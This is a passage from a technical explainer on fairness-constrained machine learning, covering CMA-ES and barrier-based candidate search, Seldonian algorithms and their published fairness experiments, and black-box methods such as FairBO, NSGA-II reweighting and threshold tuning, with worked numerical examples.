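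2|1 − s| + 0.1 − 0.3

and a model needs a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 for the search to expect it to pass. (A real search would have to estimate both the error and the gap from the candidate data.)

The search starts at the least-squares solution, s = 0.67 and b = 0, with σ = 0.3 and a circular cloud, so C is the identity matrix. The six trial models might be these:

| Model | s | b | Squared error | Predicted bound | Score | Rank |
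|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | −0.12 | 0.905 | −0.08 | −0.905 | 1 |
| B | 1.03 | 0.24 | 1.120 | −0.14 | −1.120 | 2 |
| C | 0.82 | −0.30 | 0.827 | +0.16 | −100,000.16 | 3 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.678 | +0.40 | −100,000.40 | 4 |
| E | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.804 | +0.82 | −100,000.82 | 5 |
| F | 0.28 | −0.15 | 1.138 | +1.24 | −100,001.24 | 6 |

Model D is the most accurate of the six but ranks fourth, so it has no influence on the new centre. The default weights for the top three are 0.637, 0.285 and 0.078. Their steps, in units of σ, are (0.9, −0.4), (1.2, 0.8) and (0.5, −1.0), and the weighted average is (0.95, −0.11). The centre therefore moves from (0.67, 0) to

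(0.67 + 0.3 × 0.95, 0 − 0.3 × 0.11) ≈ (0.96, −0.03)

which is a model that the search expects to pass.

After this move, the path p_σ has a length of 1.14, which is shorter than the average of 1.25 under random ranking, so σ falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292. The new covariance matrix has 1.09 and 0.81 on its diagonal and −0.03 elsewhere. In the next generation, the standard deviation will be about 0.30 for the slopes and 0.26 for the constants. The cloud has become longer in the direction that reduced the gap and narrower in the other.

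Further generations should move the slope back towards 0.9, since the most accurate model predicted to pass the safety test has s = 0.9, b = 0 and an error of 0.83. With the ordinary margin instead of the doubled one, the limit would be s = 0.875 and the error 0.80, so doubling the margin raises the error by about 0.03 in this example.

### Why the height of the barrier does not matter

CMA-ES uses the scores only to rank the models. If the constant in the barrier were −10 instead of −100,000, models A to F would keep the same order, and the new centre, step size and covariance matrix would be identical. Hansen calls this property invariance to order-preserving transformations of the objective. The user therefore does not have to tune the constant, as long as it is low enough. If it were −0.5, model C would score −0.66 and rank above both models expected to pass.

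Ranking also prevents an enormous penalty from dominating an update. Model B beats C by almost 100,000 points and A beats B by only 0.2, but each difference counts as one place in the ranking. If an optimiser instead fitted a smooth curve to the scores, a jump as large as the one between B and C could badly distort the curve.

The same property means that CMA-ES does not account for how much accuracy it gives up. When none of the trial models is expected to pass, it moves towards smaller violations regardless of accuracy. When some are expected to pass, even a very inaccurate one ranks above a highly accurate model that narrowly misses the limit.

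### Other ways to handle the constraint

A search could discard models predicted to fail and draw again. Hansen recommends this resampling when the best solution is not too close to the limit. Nomura, Shibata and Hamano (2026) give the same caveat for their Python library *cmaes*, which uses resampling to enforce upper and lower bounds on each parameter. Fairness constraints tend not to meet this condition, because when fairness reduces accuracy, the best permitted model is usually right at the limit. Resampling can also be slow at the start. In the hiring example, about 15% of the first draws fall within the permitted range, so finding six models would take about 41 draws. The barrier function uses all the draws, but near the limit it still ranks many models by their violation alone.

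The search can also repair each failing model by moving it to the nearest permitted one. This is easy if a parameter has only exceeded its maximum, but finding the nearest model with an acceptable approval gap requires its own search. Hansen also warns that simple repairs can disrupt the step-size control. *A Covariance Matrix Self-Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Optimization under Linear Constraints* (2018) avoids this problem by moving the search along the surface that the constraints define. But the method requires constraints that are linear in the parameters, and approval rates are not linear in a model's weights.

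Adaptive penalties can rank a good model that narrowly fails the test above a poor one that passes. One formula in Hansen's tutorial, which he had not tested, gives each failing model a loss equal to the median loss of the passing models in the same generation plus α times its squared violation. In the table, the median loss of A and B is 1.013. With α = 1, model C gets a loss of 1.013 + 0.16² = 1.038, so it ranks ahead of B. This could help the search approach the limit from both sides, but the result depends on α. Hansen suggests choosing α so that the penalties are about as large as the differences in loss.

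Stochastic ranking makes the same choice at random. It sorts the models by comparing neighbours, and when at least one of a pair violates the constraint, a random draw decides whether to compare them by performance or by violation. The user must still set the probability, but it does not depend on the units of the loss.

The augmented Lagrangian method adjusts its penalties as it goes. *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) gives the formula, which for a constraint g ≤ 0 becomes

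loss + λg + max(0, g)²/(2p)

The method minimises this expression, updates the multiplier λ and the penalty parameter p according to how well the solution meets the constraint, and repeats. The paper objects that these updates assume constraints without noise. That is less of a problem in candidate selection because scoring the same model twice on the same candidate data gives the same predicted bound, even though that bound may be wrong about the population.

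pycma, a larger Python library for CMA-ES, includes an augmented Lagrangian. *Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization* (2025) used it as a baseline on a problem with 5,000 parameters, with C restricted to its diagonal to save computation. The search reduced the objective by 1.2% in about 5,000 evaluations and then made no further progress in a run of 500,000 iterations. This was one problem of an unusual size, and it does not reveal whether the constraint handling, the diagonal matrix or the number of parameters was to blame.

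All of these methods try models that break the constraint. This is harmless when trying a model means scoring it on recorded data, but it could be dangerous when it means treating a patient. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024) adapts CMA-ES for such cases.

### The Seldonian Toolkit's two routes

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* describes two ways to carry out candidate selection. One uses a barrier function with a choice of five optimisers: Powell, Nelder–Mead, CG, BFGS and CMA-ES. The other uses gradient descent. The library's *CandidateSelection* class uses the barrier function with Powell by default.

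Powell's method improves the model along one direction at a time and gradually replaces its directions with ones that have led to progress. Nelder–Mead keeps a set of d + 1 models, which form a triangle when there are two parameters, and repeatedly replaces the worst with a point on the opposite side of the others. Like CMA-ES, it uses only comparisons between scores, so the height of the barrier doesn't affect it. But Hansen notes that with more than about ten parameters, its points can collapse into a few dimensions, leaving the others unexplored. CMA-ES avoids this by changing its covariance matrix slowly.

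Conjugate gradient (CG) and BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, require slopes. The SciPy library, which supplies both methods, can estimate these slopes by changing each parameter slightly. Both methods are poorly suited to a barrier. When the score is the share of correct decisions, the estimated slope is usually zero. If the change crosses the limit, the score jumps by the full height of the barrier and the estimated slope is enormous. Hansen recommends CMA-ES for cases where these two methods fail because of sharp bends, jumps or local optima.

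The gradient route works with a Lagrangian,

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ g(θ)

where f is now the loss and g is the predicted upper bound. The toolkit's function *gradient_descent_adam* lowers L by changing θ and at the same time raises it by changing λ. While the predicted bound is above 0, λ grows and pushes the model towards the permitted range. Once the bound is below 0, λ shrinks and accuracy regains importance. In the hiring example, the two forces balance at a slope of 0.9 when λ is 0.7. This is the weight that a user of an ordinary penalty would have to find by trial and error. At the end, the function chooses the model with the lowest loss among those it visited that met the predicted constraints.

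When accuracy and the constraint conflict, plain gradient descent typically fails by oscillating across the constraint's limit. The toolkit uses Adam, a version of gradient descent with momentum, and its developers report that this reduced the oscillation in every problem they had tested. The search can also produce a number that is undefined or too large to represent, in which case the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF).

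The choice between the gradient and barrier routes depends on the model and the problem. The gradient route needs a differentiable loss and predicted bound, so for classification *Variants* replaces yes/no decisions with probabilities. These probabilities can satisfy the constraint when the decisions do not. But the gradient route suits neural networks, and it is the only one the toolkit supports for reinforcement learning. The barrier route can use the actual decisions and any score that a program can calculate. It becomes slow as the number of parameters grows, and it may stop at a poor model if the permitted range is small or far from the starting point.

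Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of black-box search and gradient descent. The closest is the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E*, which repeats an experiment from the 2019 *Science* paper. The task is to predict from nine entrance exams whether students' grades will be high or low. The toolkit's developers used gradient descent where Thomas and colleagues had used black-box search, and needed slightly less data to reach the best accuracy and to return a model every time. They attribute the difference to the optimiser. But they also used new code, ran 50 trials instead of 250 for each amount of data, and replaced the original linear classifier with logistic regression, so the optimiser's contribution is unclear.

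### What a poor search costs

A bad search can lead to NSF even when acceptable models exist. For example, if CMA-ES had stopped at model F, which has a gap of 1.44 against a limit of 0.3, the employer would almost certainly have got NSF. The toolkit's candidate selection normally sends the best model it has found to the safety test, even if that model is predicted to fail. NSF can therefore result from a constraint that is too strict, too few data, or an optimiser that stopped at the wrong model. *Advanced Topics* notes that the standard algorithm does not give the user a reason.

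A bad search can also produce a model that passes the safety test but is less accurate than it could be. If the search had stopped after one generation, at a slope of 0.96, the gap would have been only 0.09, but the squared error would have been 0.92 instead of 0.83.

Neither outcome affects the guarantee. A user who suspects the search has gone wrong can rerun it from another starting point, with a larger K or with a different optimiser, and compare the results on the candidate data. Each rerun is another chance to find a model that looks good on that data by luck. However many runs there are, only one model may go on to the safety test.

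## What happened when Seldonian methods were tested on fairness problems?

In the framework developers' published tests, Seldonian algorithms returned unfair models no more often than the user allowed, while most of the other methods exceeded the limit on at least some problems. But the Seldonian models were slightly less accurate, and on small data sets the algorithms often returned No Solution Found (NSF). Only one of the main experiments used evolutionary search, and the others used gradient descent.

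### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues had records of 43,303 university students in Brazil, with each student's gender, scores on nine entrance exams, and grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. The first task was to predict GPA from the exam scores. The constraint was that the average prediction error (predicted GPA minus actual GPA) could differ by at most 0.05 between women and men, with δ = 0.05. A model could still predict higher grades for one group if that group earned them.

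They trained each method on all the students but one, predicted the grade of the student left out, and repeated this for every student.

| Method | Size of the gap |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty, λ = 1 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
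| Quasi-Seldonian with the penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with the penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

The published figures for the three standard methods are −0.28, −0.27 and −0.27. The minus sign means that predictions were too low for women relative to men. Most of the students had GPAs near the top of the scale, so a difference of 0.27 could greatly change an applicant's rank.

The quasi-Seldonian models had a slightly higher mean squared error. Thomas and colleagues warn that the result does not mean better predictions for everyone. A model's errors can average out to almost zero in both groups while the typical individual error grows. The constraint also limits only the difference between the groups' average errors, so a model that predicted half a point too much for every student would satisfy it.

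The penalty with λ = 1 also met the limit. Thomas and colleagues reply that its error bars imply a more than 5% chance of a gap above 0.05. This experiment cannot show whether they are right, because any two of the 43,303 training sets differ by a single student. The models are therefore nearly identical, and the error bars mostly reflect differences between students. For the same reason, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm's returning a model all 43,303 times is closer to one success than to 43,303 independent ones. The comparison does show that a tenfold change in λ can make the difference between a model that meets the limit and one that misses it by a wide margin.

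The simulated hiring problem is a better check of the guarantee because the true gap is known. Thomas and colleagues ran each method on 200 simulated data sets of each size, with a limit of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The version with Hoeffding's inequality never returned a model that broke the limit, and the version with Student's t did so less than 5% of the time, but both needed thousands of applicants to return a model most of the time. Regression with a penalty always returned a model, but the models it produced from small data sets were often unfair, even with a λ that put the average gap close to 0.1.

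Both regression experiments used gradient descent, so they are evidence for the safety test but not for evolutionary search. Thomas and colleagues had already reported the student experiment in 2017.

### Five definitions of fairness

For classification, Thomas and colleagues used the same records to predict whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0. They used CMA-ES to search for the linear model weights that gave the most correct predictions. One version of the algorithm tested the result with Hoeffding's inequality and the other with Student's t, both with δ = 0.05.

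They compared these with five standard ways of training a linear classifier and with two methods designed for fairness. The first, Fairlearn, accepts limits on group rates, such as the false positive rate for women, and a tolerance. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) proposed the second, which adds a measure of unfairness at the decision boundary to logistic regression and support vector machines. In practice, it limits the covariance between group membership and the model's score, the smooth substitute described in the first section.

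For each amount of training data, Thomas and colleagues drew 250 training sets, trained every method on each, and tested the resulting models on a larger set of students left out of training. None of the models used gender as an input. They repeated this procedure for five definitions of fairness.

| Definition | Limit | Was Fairlearn set up for it? | Was Fairness Constraints designed for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
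| Disparate impact | Ratio of positive rates at least 0.80 | No | Yes |
| Demographic parity | Positive rates differ by at most 0.15 | Yes | No |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rates differ by at most 0.2 | No | No |
| Equalized odds | Tolerance of 0.35 over both error rates | Yes | No |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates differ by at most 0.2 | No | No |

Both Seldonian versions had failure rates below 5% for every fairness definition and every amount of data. The standard classifiers were usually unfair however much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints met the limits in some settings, but both had failure rates above 5% for some definitions and data sizes. With small training sets, Fairness Constraints often violated disparate impact and Fairlearn often violated demographic parity, even though they were designed for those definitions.

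With little data, the Seldonian versions often returned No Solution Found (NSF), and some of the models they returned were less accurate. With enough data, they consistently returned a model about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. The other methods always returned a model.

No Solution Found (NSF) counts as an acceptable output, so a failure rate of zero on a tiny data set may mean only that the algorithm found no solution. The results on larger data sets are more informative because the solution rate was high and the failure rate still stayed below 5%.

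Sampling error explains much of the other methods' trouble with small data sets. Suppose a training set has 200 men and 200 women, and the model predicts a high GPA for about half of them. The gap between the two rates then has a standard error of about 0.05. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit of 0.15, the measured gap would have to be about 0.07 or less. With 20,000 students of each gender, 0.14 would be low enough. Unlike a method that aims for 0.15 on the training data, a Seldonian search builds in this margin.

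### Was the comparison even-handed?

Only three of the ten pairings of a fairness method with a definition matched what the method was set up to do. For the three definitions that its code did not cover, Fairlearn enforced equalized odds instead. This is a reasonable substitute for equal opportunity and predictive equality, which equalized odds combines, but a poor one for disparate impact. For example, the lender with perfect foresight in the first section satisfied equalized odds exactly, but the ratio of its approval rates was 40/60, or 0.67, well below 0.80.

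Thomas and colleagues acknowledged these mismatches. They ran every method on every definition to show when each one happens to limit that kind of unfairness, and to emphasise that only the Seldonian algorithms limited all five kinds. The results reasonably support their claim that users can choose their own definition. They are weak evidence of how well Fairlearn or Fairness Constraints enforces the definitions it was designed for, because only the three matched pairings test that.

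The results also depend on the settings. Thomas and colleagues ran Fairlearn with tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 for fairness definitions it does not cover. A tolerance of 1.0 imposes no constraint, because two rates can never differ by more than 1, so the failures at that setting are not surprising. The team used the same three values as covariance limits for Fairness Constraints, because no simple formula converts a covariance into a ratio of positive rates.

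The choice of measure also favours Seldonian algorithms. A failure rate counts a gap of 0.151 and a gap of 0.40 as one failure each. Fairlearn has theoretical bounds on how large a violation can be, but not on how often violations occur, which is what Seldonian algorithms control.

The most useful missing comparison would add a safety test to the other methods. The proof in the second section shows that any method can supply the candidate, so Fairlearn could train a model that is returned only if it passes the safety test on held-out data. Thomas and colleagues suggest this combination but did not test it. Its failure rate would also have been at most about 5%, and its accuracy and solution rate would have shown whether CMA-ES finds better candidates than a method built for fairness.

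### Reruns with newer software

The Seldonian Toolkit's developers later repeated the classification experiment with gradient descent instead of CMA-ES. They also replaced version 0.2.0 of Fairlearn with version 0.7.0, which supports more of the five fairness definitions. The old version never reached the best accuracy in the original experiment. The new version came close to it with almost any amount of data, but it still violated the constraints, and at most data sizes it had a high probability of violating the one for disparate impact. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm was again the only method that met every constraint at every data size, and it again needed the most data.

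The rerun limits the demographic parity gap to 0.2 instead of the 0.15 given in the *Science* supplement. It also leaves out the version with Hoeffding's inequality because the toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms.

Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, the loan tutorial from the first section, makes a more closely matched comparison. It uses the German Credit data, which classify 1,000 people as high or low credit risks, and the 0.9 limit applies to the ratio between the rates at which men and women are classed as high-risk. The developers treated the 1,000 people as the whole population so they could calculate each model's true ratio. They drew 50 data sets from this population at random, with replacement, and trained on 15 different fractions of each.

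The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a model that broke the constraint. Plain logistic regression and all four Fairlearn settings often did. But even with 1,000 records, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned "No Solution Found" (NSF) instead of a model.

Fairlearn compares each group with the overall average rather than with the other group, so the developers repeated the experiment with a constraint that does the same. This constraint is easier to satisfy because the overall average always lies between the two groups' rates, but Fairlearn's models were still frequently unfair. The result answers part of the objection to the original comparison, although Fairlearn still had no safety test and always had to return a model.

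Seldonian ML included a baseline classifier that labelled people at random, with a 50% chance of "high risk" for everyone. It also never broke the constraint, which shows that a low failure rate means little unless the model is also accurate.

### Fair representations

Two later studies apply the framework to encoders, the models from the second section that re-encode people's data for others to use. The company that trains an encoder may not know what its customers will predict, so the constraint limits every model that uses the encoded data. Each model's rates of positive predictions for different groups may differ by at most ε.

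*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* limits how differently any later model can treat groups by keeping mutual information low. Mutual information here measures how much the encoded data reveal about a person's group. On the Adult income data, with gender as the protected attribute, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, it has to be below about 0.0044.

The researchers trained encoders on ten resampled data sets at each of six sizes. Their algorithm returned an encoder every time, and none violated the constraint. An encoder trained with no fairness constraint violated it in more than 10% of runs when it had less than 65% of the training data. However, the strict limit was far too cautious, pushing the gap almost to zero and making later predictions poor.

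For their main comparison, the researchers therefore relaxed the limit. With ε reduced to 0.08, they allowed an estimated mutual information of 0.32 on the Adult data, more than 70 times the strict limit for the looser ε of 0.2. On UTK-Face, which contains face photographs with ethnicity as the protected attribute, they allowed 1.18. The failure rate stayed at or below 10% on both data sets, and predictions were about as good as those from other methods. But the researchers had to estimate how far they could relax the limit, and they acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer applies, so the results show only that the adjusted method worked on these two data sets.

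Luo and colleagues replaced mutual information with the trained adversary described in the second section. They compared their algorithm with six other methods on the Adult data, a California income data set, and insurance records from the Heritage Health data set. For each limit ε, they trained every method on 20 randomly drawn training sets, with δ = 0.1. They used only 10% of the training data for the safety test.

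The Seldonian algorithm met the fairness limit, ε, in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Most of the other methods failed more often as ε became smaller. They did even worse when the later model was used to predict the protected attribute, which is the hardest case for a method meant to guarantee fairness in every use. On the health data, several of them also failed more often when the later model predicted a patient's age instead of the measure of illness used for tuning.

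Two of the six did keep their failure rates low, ICVAE on the Adult and health data and FARE on all three data sets. FARE also gives a high-confidence bound on unfairness, but the user cannot set its limit directly, and its bounds were often several times larger than the ε that Luo and colleagues wanted. Their own algorithm tended to allow better predictions than either method, especially for small ε.

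Both studies used gradient-based search, as is natural for neural networks with many parameters.

### How much can so few runs show?

If an algorithm has no failures in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. The table gives this limit for the number of runs in each experiment at a single setting, such as one data size. The limit is higher for the experiments that had some failures.

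| Experiment | Search | Allowed rate δ | Runs per setting | Highest rate consistent with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring simulation | Gradient descent | 5% | 200 | 1.5% |
| Student classification | CMA-ES | 5% | 250 | 1.2% |
| Student classification, rerun | Gradient descent | 5% | 50 | 5.8% |
| German Credit | Gradient descent | 5% | 50 | 5.8% |
| Fair representations, 2023 | Gradient descent | 10% | 10 | 26% |
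| Fair representations, 2025 | Gradient descent | 10% | 20 | 14% |

Only the first two experiments had enough runs at a single setting for zero failures to confirm that the failure rate was below δ. In the 2025 study, an algorithm with two failures in 20 runs would appear to meet the 10% limit exactly, but its true failure rate could be as high as 28%. Combining results across data sizes or limits helps somewhat, but less than one would expect from the total number of runs. On German Credit, for example, the smaller training sets were subsets of the larger ones, and many of the runs on them returned NSF.

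Only the accuracy and the solution rate, not the failure rate, can show whether CMA-ES searches well. In the student classification experiment, they show that CMA-ES can find good candidates for a linear model with nine exam scores as inputs. Weber and colleagues' work on delayed effects provides more evidence for CMA-ES, but none of the fairness experiments in this section used evolutionary search on a neural network.

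### Evidence from outside the group

Thomas co-wrote both studies of fair representations, and the toolkit's developers wrote both tutorials. As of late 2026, nobody outside this group seems to have published a replication of the student experiments.

Recent comparisons by other researchers have mostly tested methods that are not Seldonian. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares two baselines with four ways of training a neural network under fairness constraints, using income data from the US census. All six use gradients and none is Seldonian. The constrained methods were generally fairer than the baselines, but one of them, Switching Subgradient, was about as unfair and as accurate as unconstrained training because its settings favoured accuracy.

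The benchmark also indicates how much a fairness measure can change on new data. Over ten runs of unconstrained training, the gap in separation, a measure related to equalized odds, averaged 0.124 on the training data and 0.155 on the test data. The gap in independence, which is related to demographic parity, rose only from 0.095 to 0.098. A model that barely met a limit on the training data could therefore miss it on new data if the limit were on separation, but stay close to it if the limit were on independence.

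*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) uses a different method, which trains a classifier by minimising a bound that also serves as the guarantee for the finished model. The bounds were close to the measured error and unfairness in all of the experiments except for a deterministic classifier on medical spending data. The paper compares its bounds with earlier ones by Oneto and colleagues, but not with a Seldonian algorithm. A direct comparison should be feasible, since the experiments included the German Credit dataset.

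*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares Seldonian algorithms with its own method only conceptually, not by experiment. It objects that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate an existing model trained by another algorithm. This is only partly true, because a safety test can accept or reject a vendor's model as long as the vendor has not used the safety data. But the test provides no way to repair a model that fails.

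## What can be done when the learner can only be retrained, not modified?

A bank that cannot modify a vendor's training program can still choose the program's settings, select the features, weight the training examples and set the score an applicant needs. A black-box search can try many such choices and keep the ones that produce accurate and fair models.

In experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly on small public data sets, these searches often found models that were fairer but slightly less accurate. None of the searches guarantees that the chosen model will be fair to new people, because each selects a model based on its measured fairness on a sample. But the user can run a separate safety test on the chosen model.

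### Searching a program's settings

In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021) searched only a program's hyperparameters, the settings that a user fixes before training. When they trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) with randomly chosen settings to predict reoffending, accepting a drop in accuracy from 69% to 67% could reduce the gap between two groups from 0.13 to 0.04.

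Each trial requires a full training run, so a method called FairBO uses two Gaussian processes to get as much information as possible from few trials. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting as a normal distribution, with a small standard deviation near settings already tried and a larger one further away. One process predicts the error, f(x), of the model trained with settings x, and the other predicts its unfairness, c(x).

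1. Train a model with each of a few random settings (five in the experiments) and measure its error and unfairness on validation data.
2. Fit the two Gaussian processes to the results so far.
3. Find the settings with the highest value of EI(x) × Pr(c(x) ≤ ε), where ε is the fairness limit.
4. Train a model with those settings, measure it, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.
5. Return the settings with the lowest error among those that met the limit.

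EI is the expected improvement, the average amount by which the new model's error would fall below f*, the lowest error of any fair model so far. A result no better than f* counts as an improvement of zero. If the predicted error has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

EI(x) = σ[zΦ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (f* − μ)/σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of z reversed and σ² in place of σ.)

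Suppose the best fair model so far has an error of 0.20, the limit on the gap is 0.05, and the search is considering two settings.

| | Predicted error | Predicted gap | EI | Pr(gap ≤ 0.05) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep trees | 0.180 ± 0.020 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.0217 | 0.07 | 0.0014 |
| Shallow trees | 0.195 ± 0.010 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.84 | 0.0059 |

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would try the deep trees because their expected improvement is three times as large. FairBO multiplies expected improvement by the probability of meeting the limit, so it tries the shallow trees, which are far more likely to meet it. Unlike the barrier function in a Seldonian search, this product can still favour settings that will probably fail if the possible gain is large enough.

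There is no f* until the search has found a fair model, so until then the search maximises the probability of meeting the limit and ignores the error. With several constraints, it can multiply the probabilities of meeting each one, which assumes that they are independent, or record only whether a model meets all of them. The method also works if the only feedback on fairness is yes or no.

Perrone and colleagues tested FairBO on the Adult income data, German Credit and COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. They used 70% of each for training and 30% for validation. When they tuned a random forest on Adult with a limit of 0.05 on the gap in positive predictions, FairBO found a good fair model five times faster than random search. In one example run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept trying accurate but unfair settings and never found a fair model. Random search found one, but it was no more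 accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which is right about 76% of the time.

They also tuned a linear model and compared it with methods designed for fairness. For each method, the table gives the error of the best model found with a gap of at most 0.1.

| Method | What it changes | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERM | Training | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| Zafar and colleagues | Training | 0.187 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
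| Adversarial debiasing | Training | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.327 |
| SMOTE | Training data | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| FERM preprocessing | Training data | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.343 |
| FairBO | Hyperparameters | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |

FairBO came second on all three data sets, behind FERM, which builds the constraint into the training of certain kinds of model. On Adult, adversarial debiasing had the same error as predicting a low income for everyone. FairBO also found better fair models when it was used to set the hyperparameters of two methods designed for fairness, adversarial debiasing and Zafar and colleagues' method.

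Perrone and colleagues found that the ordinary settings with the most influence on fairness were usually those that control regularisation, which keeps a model simple to prevent overfitting. Examples are the maximum depth of the trees in a random forest and the strength of the penalty on large weights in a linear model. A very strong penalty pushes every weight towards zero, and a model whose weights are all zero treats everyone the same, so it has no gap between groups under any of the usual definitions of fairness. Some of the gain in fairness may therefore come from models that distinguish less between people in general.

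The errors and gaps in this comparison come from the same validation data the search used to choose the settings. For German Credit, that is only 300 people. If 100 of them were women and the model classed 70% of each group as good risks, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 0.056. A model with a measured gap of 0.09 could easily have a true gap of 0.15, well above the limit of 0.1. Choosing the best of 100 settings makes such underestimates more likely.

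### Searching for a Pareto front

Users must set FairBO's limit in advance, but they often do not know how much a limit will raise the overall error. La Cava (2023), in *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models*, points out that keeping the difference in error rates below 1% might raise the overall error by 1% on one data set and by 50% on another. He therefore recommends giving the user a Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one objective without becoming worse on another.

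One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm published in 2000, uses this relation to decide which models survive.

| Model | Error | Gap | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.20 | None | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.12 | None | 1 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.04 | None | 1 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.15 | B | 2 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.10 | C | 2 |
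| F | 0.26 | 0.16 | B, C, D, E | 3 |

The algorithm groups models into fronts by non-dominated sorting. Front 1 contains the models that no other model dominates, front 2 contains those that no other model dominates once front 1 is removed, and so on. In each generation, NSGA-II creates new candidates by combining and randomly changing existing ones, sorts old and new together, and fills the next generation one front at a time. If only part of a front fits, it prefers models that are far from their neighbours on that front, which keeps the trade-offs varied.

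Searching for a whole front doesn't require the user to choose a limit or a penalty weight in advance, but it uses many of the training runs on models the user would never accept. Perrone and colleagues compared FairBO with two Bayesian methods that search for a whole front, giving each the same number of training runs on the Adult dataset. The two methods found better fronts overall, but FairBO found better models within the limit of 0.05. A user who already has a limit, for example from a regulation, is probably better off searching for the best model that meets it.

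Genetic algorithms can also choose which features the training program receives. *Fair Feature Selection* (2023) compared a Pareto-based algorithm for this task with a lexicographic one, which gives accuracy priority over fairness. The lexicographic algorithm produced classifiers that were more accurate overall and no less fair. At the time, nearly all genetic algorithms for fair classification used the Pareto approach.

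### Weighting the training examples

Many training programs accept a weight for each example and minimise

w₁ × (loss on example 1) + w₂ × (loss on example 2) + …

Raising the weights of one group's examples makes errors on that group count more during training. La Cava's method, FOMO, uses NSGA-II to search for weights between 0 and 1. For each candidate set of weights, the learner trains a model in its usual way, and the search uses only the finished model's error and unfairness. FOMO therefore works with almost any learner that accepts weights.

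Searching for every weight separately is hard when there are many examples. La Cava also tried searching only the parameters of a meta-model, a small model that calculates each person's weight from protected attributes such as age, race and sex. On a sample of the Adult data, this reduced the number of values to search from 1,010 to 8 with a logistic meta-model, or to 91 with a small neural network.

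The meta-model also restricts which weights are possible. It gives two people of the same age, race and sex the same weight, even if one has a high income and the other a low one. It can make errors on older women count more, but making missed high incomes among them count more than wrongly predicted ones requires a method that can give each person a separate weight.

In the experiments, unfairness covered combinations of attributes as well as single ones. A model can have equal error rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, while making all its errors on Black men and white women. To catch such cases, the measure looks at many groups and reports the largest value of

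(share of all people who are in the group and have a negative outcome) × |group's false positive rate − overall false positive rate|

A second version does the same for positive outcomes and false negatives. Multiplying by the share makes the measure more reliable on new data, but it also gives small groups little weight. If 1% of people are in a group and have a negative outcome, and the group's false positive rate is 30 points too high, the result is only 0.003, while a two-point difference for a group with a 40% share gives 0.008.

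La Cava compared FOMO with GerryFair, an earlier method for the same kind of fairness. GerryFair alternates between training a classifier and finding the group it treats worst, and its final model combines the classifiers from all the rounds. Each method could return up to 100 models, and La Cava compared the sets by hypervolume, the area of possible results they dominate. If error and unfairness both run from 0 to 1, a model with error 0.2 and unfairness 0.1 dominates an area of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Adding a model with error 0.3 and unfairness 0.02 increases the total by 0.7 × 0.08, to about 0.78.

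The tests used four data sets with between 395 and 2,020 people, and two training programs, logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees). Over 20 random splits of each data set into training and test halves, FOMO produced significantly better sets of models than GerryFair with both programs on every data set except the smallest, Student, where only the logistic regression versions did better. The meta-models were not significantly better than separate weights, although La Cava had expected them to reduce overfitting. Their main benefit was a much smaller search. GerryFair was the only competing method tested, so other fairness methods might have done better than either FOMO or GerryFair.

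### Adjusting only the predictions

A user who cannot retrain the model can still change how its scores become decisions. The simplest approach is to try many thresholds and keep the one with the best result. This works even if the user can't see anyone's protected attributes, as long as someone who can see them reports how fair each set of decisions is.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested this on the Adult data in 2021. The learner did not know anyone's gender or the formula of the metric, which was

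(TP rate for men × TN rate for men × TP rate for women × TN rate for women)^(1/4)

Here the TP rate is the share of high-income people whom the model identifies correctly, and the TN rate is the same share for low-income people. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.736 on test data. Searching for a better threshold raised this to 0.812, and the team's weighting method, introduced in the first section, reached 0.822.

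Their method finds the weights by solving equations. In the simplest case, it assumes that

metric ≈ a × (share of all people correctly predicted high) + b × (share correctly predicted low)

and measures the metric for two classifiers to find a and b. Suppose one classifier has shares of 0.30 and 0.40 and scores 0.65, while the other has shares of 0.20 and 0.60 and scores 0.60. Then

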